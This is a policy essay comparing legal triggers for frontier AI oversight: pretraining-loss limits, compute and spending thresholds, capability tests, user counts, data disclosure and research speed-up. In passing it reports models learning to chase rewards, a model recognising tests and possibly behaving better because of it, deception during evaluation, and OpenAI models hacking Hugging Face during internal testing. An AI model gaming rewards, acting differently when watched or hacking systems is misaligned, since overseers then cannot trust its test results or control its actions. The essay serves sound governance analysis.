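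By November 2026, OpenAI's released models had reached a loss of 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732. A loss of 0.761 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 47 percent, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4o, which had a loss of 0.904.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* and notes that OpenAI staff quickly described it as less than a specific proposal.

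Such a limit is more demanding than the thresholds in current law, which only trigger duties such as testing. Loss could be used for either purpose, and it has some advantages over compute and ordinary benchmarks. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as exam scores do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, so they could notify a regulator in advance, though they can't predict it as reliably as the number of operations a run will use.

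### The acceleration of 2026

METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as 4 to 10. At the faster rate, OpenAI's unreleased model is about ten weeks of progress away from a loss of 0.70.

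The break may reflect OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been, rather than research itself suddenly becoming seven times as fast. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. A new base model around March 2026 then brought two years of research into use at once, and larger runs followed. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

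Anthropic's figures give this some support. 机器之心 lists losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year over the first three years and at a rate of 0.043 a year over the next seven months, so the pace roughly doubled, a much smaller change than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off. Even a steady fall in loss requires faster and faster growth in effective compute, since the remaining error gets harder to remove.

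Loss by release date also can't show how much of the improvement came from better data, because the newer models may have used more compute, better data, better designs or all three. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That plot could let a regulator begin to separate efficiency from scale, which is probably why companies would hesitate to publish it.

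Oddly, the break doesn't appear in measures of what the models can do. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's own index changed pace at the corresponding time. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and progress there can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. Techkoll points out that this is a hypothesis in an informal note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

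The hypothesis fits the earlier record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, mainly on mathematics and programming. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat during this period, so a trigger based on loss would have missed one of the largest changes in what models could do. When the loss later began to fall faster, there was no matching change in the capability trend.

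### Anthropic's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious for a legal trigger is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as shown by the figures 机器之心 reproduces from his article. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

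| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A threshold at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o1 and o3, although they scored higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes the same gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is a worse measure here than the EU's cumulative compute count, which at least includes the operations used after pretraining. A loss threshold would also miss the improvement in the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's worked solutions, because that training did not change their base models' pretraining loss.

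Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the measure, or stop caring about it, once it becomes a limit. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format that the model handles badly. Any of these could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure would cost the developer almost nothing. By contrast, a developer could lower its score on a broad index of the finished model's abilities only by selling a weaker product or lying.

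Davidmanheim thinks that pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it on one known dataset. An independent tester could prevent this by using secret text. It would be harder for the tester to detect that a developer had deliberately left a base model unfinished, and doing so would probably require inspecting the last stage of training. Raw compute compares fairly well here, because a developer can't reduce its operation count by changing a few settings at the end of training.

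Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. In automated audits of four models that went through post-training together, the average misbehaviour score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest.

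That evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges. It comes from four models made by one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning, leaving monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors would improve too. This objection applies mainly to a cap, because a legal trigger that leads only to tests and reports gives companies much less reason to change how they train.

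He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of the finished model. That seems about right for oversight laws, since a regulator could treat low loss as a reason to examine a model without treating high loss as a reason to ignore one.

### A test drawn from OpenAI's own code

OpenAI measured all 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Because the code is private, copies are unlikely to have leaked into the training data, and skill with code matters for cyberattacks and AI research. But testing only on code means that a change in the training mixture can look like a general improvement.

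Suppose a developer raises the share of code in its training data from 10 to 20 percent and keeps the total number of tokens the same. As a rough approximation, assume that the model learns code only from code and prose only from prose, with the exponent of 0.28 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The part of the loss that comes from limited data then falls by 18 percent on code and rises by 3 percent on prose. If that part had contributed 0.1 to the loss on code, the measured loss on code would fall by 0.018. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026, although the model would predict prose slightly less well.

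Real models transfer some learning between code and prose, so the trade-off is usually milder. Developers still adjust the share of code in the training mixture, as the Olmo 3 team did, and Raschka mentions it as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring gains.

The training code's similarity to OpenAI's codebase matters as well as its amount. A model that has seen more programs in OpenAI's style, with the same libraries and naming habits, will predict the codebase better without necessarily being a better programmer. The same is true if an earlier OpenAI model wrote part of the codebase and later models trained on similar output. This doesn't show that OpenAI's figures are misleading. A seven-fold acceleration is a lot to explain by a change in the training mixture, and Anthropic saw some improvement on different text. But a regulator shouldn't treat a fall in this loss as an equal rise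 in general ability, and especially not in a field like virology, which a company's source code contains little about.

Lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions. If a model raises the probability of a token that was already its first choice from 60 to 90 percent, the loss on that token falls by 0.41, but its top prediction stays the same.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

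### Why two companies' losses don't compare

Each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces spreads the same total error over more tokens. Suppose Model A splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200. Model B splits the same passage into 400 tokens and has an average loss of 0.55, for a total of 220. Model B predicted the passage less well, even though its loss per token is lower.

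Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make them look closer to it than they really are. The simplest correction is to divide the total by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = total loss/(bytes × ln 2)

This gives 0.29 for model A and 0.32 for model B, which puts them in the right order. OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment isn't hard, and the arithmetic is indeed easy.

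The problem can also arise within one company. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it probably splits text into fewer tokens and gives a higher loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should relative to GPT-4, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The fall in loss during 2026 would be unaffected if the later models all share a tokenizer.

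Besides a common unit, a shared test would need an independent body to keep the test text secret. The text would have to include prose, science, code and several languages, with a separate result for each, so that a change in the training mixture would show up as a gain in one result and a loss in another. The body would have to give every model the same amount of preceding text for each prediction, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. It would also need enough text to measure differences of 0.01 or less with confidence.

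The test text must be replaced regularly, since any passage that leaks may end up in training data. New text might be easier or harder than the old, but testers could correct for this by scoring a few fixed reference models on both sets. They would also need access to each developer's base model as it stood at the end of pretraining, which companies rarely give to outsiders. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. Those evaluators could run such a test, but a legal threshold would require every other large developer to admit them as well.

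## Other triggers for oversight

Instead of basing a trigger on the training run, legislators could regulate models that show a dangerous ability in tests, companies that spend heavily on AI research, or products with many users. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, industry and government mostly agree that AI law should recognise a distinct category for the most advanced systems. The frameworks that CSIS compared also impose mostly the same duties, such as assessing risks and publishing a safety plan, but they differ on what to govern.

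### California's criteria

California law sets criteria for choosing a trigger. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether others can verify the answer. It must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

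Compute does well on early warning and fairly well on simplicity. Outside verification is possible but untried. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes programs that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against a developer who disguises a training run, and they are less accurate when a run is split across several cloud companies.

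Because data quality varies, a trigger should pass two more tests. It should respond when better data makes a model more capable at the same compute, and it should be hard for a developer to avoid while keeping the capability. California's criteria only imply the first test, in the requirement that the definition apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

### Testing for dangerous abilities

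The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition of covered models based on the capabilities that make these laws necessary. The definition would change as models improve. A regulator could then cover any model that reaches a certain score on tests of, say, virology or hacking.

Such a trigger would respond fully to data quality, because a model's score doesn't depend on whether its ability came from more compute, better text or a stronger teacher. It could also distinguish two models with the same general ability but different knowledge of biology. Companies already use capability thresholds voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

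Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) caution in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Other researchers have proposed thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Raman and colleagues reply that for rare catastrophes, such estimates may give a range too broad to be much help in setting a threshold.

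A capability trigger does badly on California's first criterion because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when it is hardest to establish what a model can do. They also object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them new duties. This is a strong objection to a law that uses capability alone to decide who is covered. It is weaker where another trigger already requires testing, although developers could still test half-heartedly.

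Even a test conducted honestly can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 problems. A model that solves such problems 55 percent of the time would still score below 50 about one time in seven. With 1,000 problems, this would happen less than one time in a thousand, but realistic tests of hacking or laboratory skill involve long tasks, and few evaluators can run a thousand of them. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. Lowering the pass mark on the 100-problem test to 45 would reduce the chance of missing this model to about one in 60, but the law would then cover more models that lack the ability.

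Developers can also influence the score. Leaked questions raise it, but this matters less here because a higher score brings a model under the law. Lowering the score is more worrying, because a developer could filter a subject out of the training data, score low on the test, and restore the knowledge afterwards with a small fraction of the original compute. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was unusually good at this. Raman and colleagues treat deception during evaluation as a risk in its own right because it undermines the tests for other risks.

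Testing every model would take a lot of staff. The models that Mertens and colleagues studied appeared at about 27 a month, while the EU AI Office has only a few dozen evaluators. Outside testers could take on some of the work. California recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The governor has ordered state agencies to put both into effect faster.

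Capability tests can also miss poor safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's latest models at the time, which fell below SB 53's compute threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A trigger based on the ability to solve hard problems would not have revealed this weakness.

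### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and uses models internally.

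They argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it. A spending trigger would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its next model, and would have spared regulators a dispute about how to count the compute behind o1.

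Under this approach, a regulator doesn't need to define what counts as a new model either. A company could report regularly on any major new capabilities in the models it is training, storing or using, and sooner if it makes a decision that substantially raises the risk. These reports would also cover the Claude models that fall below SB 53's compute threshold.

A duty to assess a company's activities as a whole would also cover cases where differences in training data divide dangerous abilities between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer whose most capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but who also has a weaker model with that knowledge. Either model might look acceptable when tested separately, but someone using the two together could do more harm.

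Spending compares well with compute on California's criteria. A company knows its budget before the year begins, and auditors can check its accounts. Spending has to be defined carefully, though. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, counts money attributable to developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. This prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by spreading a cost over several years. But because security and evaluation count, a company just below the threshold could stay there by spending less on safety.

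A company might split its research among subsidiaries to avoid oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. The FRONTIER Act adds up the figures of all affiliated companies to prevent such splitting.

Small companies are a harder problem. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's solutions would cost around $1,400 in computing, roughly 1/700,000 of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, and no accounting rule can close a gap that wide. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

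A spending threshold also becomes outdated, much as a compute threshold does. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year, a training run that cost $70 million would cost $7 million a year later at the same prices, so smaller companies could reach that ability without spending close to $1 billion. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's fixed compute threshold will need repeated updates for this reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that a spending threshold needs fewer updates, but only if the law's purpose is to watch the leading companies.

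Revenue is easier to verify than research spending but less closely related to what a company can build. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that added a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that this would let a "capital-rich, revenue-free lab" train frontier models without any duties. Such a lab would be exempt while it worked on a very powerful model and sold nothing, which is when outsiders would know least about it.

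### Counting users

The number of users measures how many people a failure could reach. California's SB 942 applies to AI companies with more than a million monthly users and requires them to mark images, audio and video made with AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A user threshold is sensible for a rule about content the public will encounter. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act also lists user numbers among its criteria for designating a model.

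The number of users is a poor trigger for oversight of dangerous capabilities because it doesn't measure what a model can do and comes too late, since a company can only estimate it before release. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing, when they had no customers. A biological design tool with a hundred users could also be more dangerous than a weak chatbot built into a popular phone, which might have a hundred million.

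Better data affects user numbers only if it makes a product more attractive. Companies can also dispute what counts as a user. A business that uses a model through an API is one customer, but may pass the model's answers on to thousands of people. Nobody can reliably count the users of a downloadable model, because copies run on private computers.

### Disclosing the data and the teacher

A law could instead require developers to describe their training data, and regulators could use those descriptions to decide which models to examine more closely. California's AB 2013 already requires public summaries of training data. It has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories. The federal draft from June would have overridden it and limited transparency reports to frontier developers.

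Disclosure would be most useful as a trigger if it covered facts that a compute count leaves out. A developer could report which models generated its synthetic data, roughly how many tokens they generated, whether the text was rewritten pages or worked solutions, and which subjects the developer filtered out. The regulator could then examine a small model trained on a frontier model's solutions, while ignoring one trained on rewritten web pages.

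*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would make the compute total reflect some of this information by including the operations used for data curation and teacher models. It would also count discarded branches of development, on the grounds that leaving them out lets developers hide much of their work. Counting the teacher would put the 14-billion-parameter student in the earlier example above the EU threshold. But the proposal excludes openly available resources, so a student trained on a free dataset could still have a low total.

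A developer can disclose its data sources before training, since it has to obtain the data first. Checking the disclosure is much harder for outsiders because most large companies keep their datasets secret. A dishonest developer could omit a teacher model with little risk of being caught, unless an employee reported it or the student model's outputs resembled the teacher's closely enough to reveal the omission.

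A regulator can also learn little about data quality from a summary of sources. "Filtered web text" could describe both the best and the worst datasets in the controlled comparisons. The regulator would have to train small models on samples of the data to estimate the difference, which is affordable but requires access to the data and some skill in training models. Disclosure is therefore a better reason to order a test than to impose costly duties.

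### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Some policymakers now worry more about what a model can do for its developer than for its users. Hashim and colleagues report that evidence of faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI has increased fears of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. California's November review also calls for transparency about automated AI research.

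A law could require a developer to measure how much AI speeds up its research, and impose stricter oversight when the speedup passes a limit. This would address a weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan identify in compute thresholds. A model above the threshold could discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train an equally powerful successor below the threshold. The successor would escape the threshold unless the law also counted the work that led to the discovery. With a measure of research speed, the regulator might have warning before the successor existed.

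The difficulty is to define the speed-up. If AI makes half of a laboratory's work five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67

The developer could truthfully report a fivefold gain on the tasks where AI helps or a gain of about 1.7-fold for the whole laboratory. The figure would change if researchers spent the saved time waiting for processors to finish their experiments. A law would have to specify which tasks to measure, the comparison without AI, and how to treat compute, and lawmakers would have to revise these rules as the research changed.

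Outsiders can't check any of this without access to internal records. METR needed such access to assess Anthropic, and could publish little of the evidence it found most useful. A company could also keep its figure low by reclassifying automated research as product development. The measure would respond to better data, since a model trained on it may do better research, but it would not cover a company that copies a strong model and does no research of its own. It is best suited to a few large laboratories that another trigger already covers.

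### Combining triggers

Two imperfect triggers can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. Suppose a compute threshold covers 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones, and a capability test identifies 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the combinations give these results:

- When heavier duties require both, the law covers 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of dangerous models and 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent of harmless ones.
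- When either is enough, it covers 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98 percent of dangerous models and 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37 percent of harmless ones.

Applying triggers in sequence therefore keeps the burden small but can't catch a model that the first one misses, which is a reason to set the first threshold low. When either trigger is enough, the figures are too optimistic if both miss the same developers. For example, compute and research spending both miss a small company that distils a stronger model, so combining them doesn't catch that company. Requiring developers to disclose teacher models is less precise than either trigger, but it adds more coverage because it misses different developers.

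The FRONTIER Act would impose stricter duties on developers that meet revenue and AI spending thresholds as well as a compute threshold. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report on it and report serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to let a licensed outside organisation continuously assess their safety measures. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in that top group.

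The bill's basic duties have no revenue test, which narrows the gap for laboratories without sales, but a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would still escape the framework and the audit. A more serious problem is that a company must cross the compute threshold to fall into any of the bill's groups. A company that spent $20 billion but kept each model below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the July text.

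The bill also allows the responsible official to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. States couldn't have filled the gap under the July text, which would have barred them from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised November version sets what Hashim and colleagues call a federal floor, which may leave states more room. It also counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

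The opposite design uses a low compute threshold only for notification. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a run costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, so most hobbyists and university projects would remain exempt. A developer above the threshold would file its planned compute, a short account of its data and teacher models, and the test results it expects. The regulator would select models for testing and could impose heavier duties only on the basis of the results.

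This would cover DeepSeek-R1, which both the EU and California thresholds miss. It would also produce more notifications. The 2025 forecast for the end of 2028 has about twice as many models above 10²⁵ FLOP as above 10²⁶. If lowering the threshold another tenfold doubled the number again, roughly 330 models would exceed 10²⁴, though the figure could easily be higher. A regulator could process several hundred short forms but could thoroughly test only a fraction of the models. It would have to choose those models well, and developers would have a reason to forecast modest results.

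### Three developers compared

Three hypothetical developers show how the designs differ. The first is an efficient laboratory that trains its best model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because of good data and methods, the model is as capable as an ordinary one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory spends $4 billion a year on AI research, earns $3 billion and has 20 million monthly users. It uses no outside teacher model, and AI already does much of its research.

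A small company downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It uses another 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train the model on a frontier system's worked solutions, until the model matches the best ones at finding flaws in software. The company spends $5 million a year and has 50,000 users.

A wasteful developer trains a model on badly filtered text with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model is no better than an ordinary one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The computing costs about $84 million. The developer spends $200 million a year in total, earns $20 million and has 100,000 users.

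A good design would cover the efficient laboratory and the small distiller, and release the wasteful developer after a brief check at most.

| Design | Efficient laboratory | Small distiller | Wasteful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Compute above 10²⁵ | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Capability tests for every model | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
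| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| More than 1 million monthly users | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Disclosure of a frontier teacher | Missed | Covered, if it reports honestly | Not covered |
| High measured speed-up of AI research | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Missed | Missed | Basic duties |
| Notification at 10²⁴, then tests | Covered | Missed, unless the base model's compute counts | Released after tests |
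| Spending above $1 billion or compute above 10²⁶, then tests | Covered | Missed | Released after tests |

Testing every model gives the right answer in all three cases, but only if the tests are accurate and funded. A spending threshold works well for the two larger developers at almost no cost. Its success with the wasteful developer is partly luck, because a richer company could waste as much compute and still be covered.

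Under the notification design, whether the small distiller must give notice depends on whose compute the law counts. If the total includes the base model's original training, the distiller exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP before doing any training of its own. So does everyone else who fine-tunes the same open model, including a student who teaches it to write in a particular style. A law could limit notification to those who train such a model on a frontier system's solutions, but it would then again depend on disclosure.

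Companies that sell access to frontier models know how much text each customer buys, so a legislature could require them to report purchases on the scale of DeepSeek's dataset, about 4.3 billion tokens. However, ordinary business customers may buy as much for harmless reasons, and a distiller could spread its purchases over several accounts. The rule would also miss distillation from an open teacher model, which has no seller to report it.

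For the larger developers, the best of these designs is probably to require notification from any that exceed either a low compute threshold or a high threshold for research spending. The spending threshold would cover a laboratory whose models became efficient enough to stay below even 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute threshold would cover one that concentrated a modest budget on a single large run. Tests would then determine whether heavier duties applied. Teacher disclosure could extend oversight to some small distillers but would probably miss many of them.

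### The Carnegie report on coverage

The summary of *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats coverage as an important early choice but does not recommend a compute figure, revenue test or group of companies. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in that choice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, went to OpenAI.

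The summary recommends that California go beyond SB 53 by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and responding to the risk of recursive self-improvement. The report builds on the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims.

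Better evaluation would make a two-stage design more practical, because compute could then be a reason to test a model instead of the main reason to regulate it. Incident reports could also help regulators find dangerous models that every advance trigger had missed, if companies below the compute threshold had to report incidents, which SB 53 does not require.
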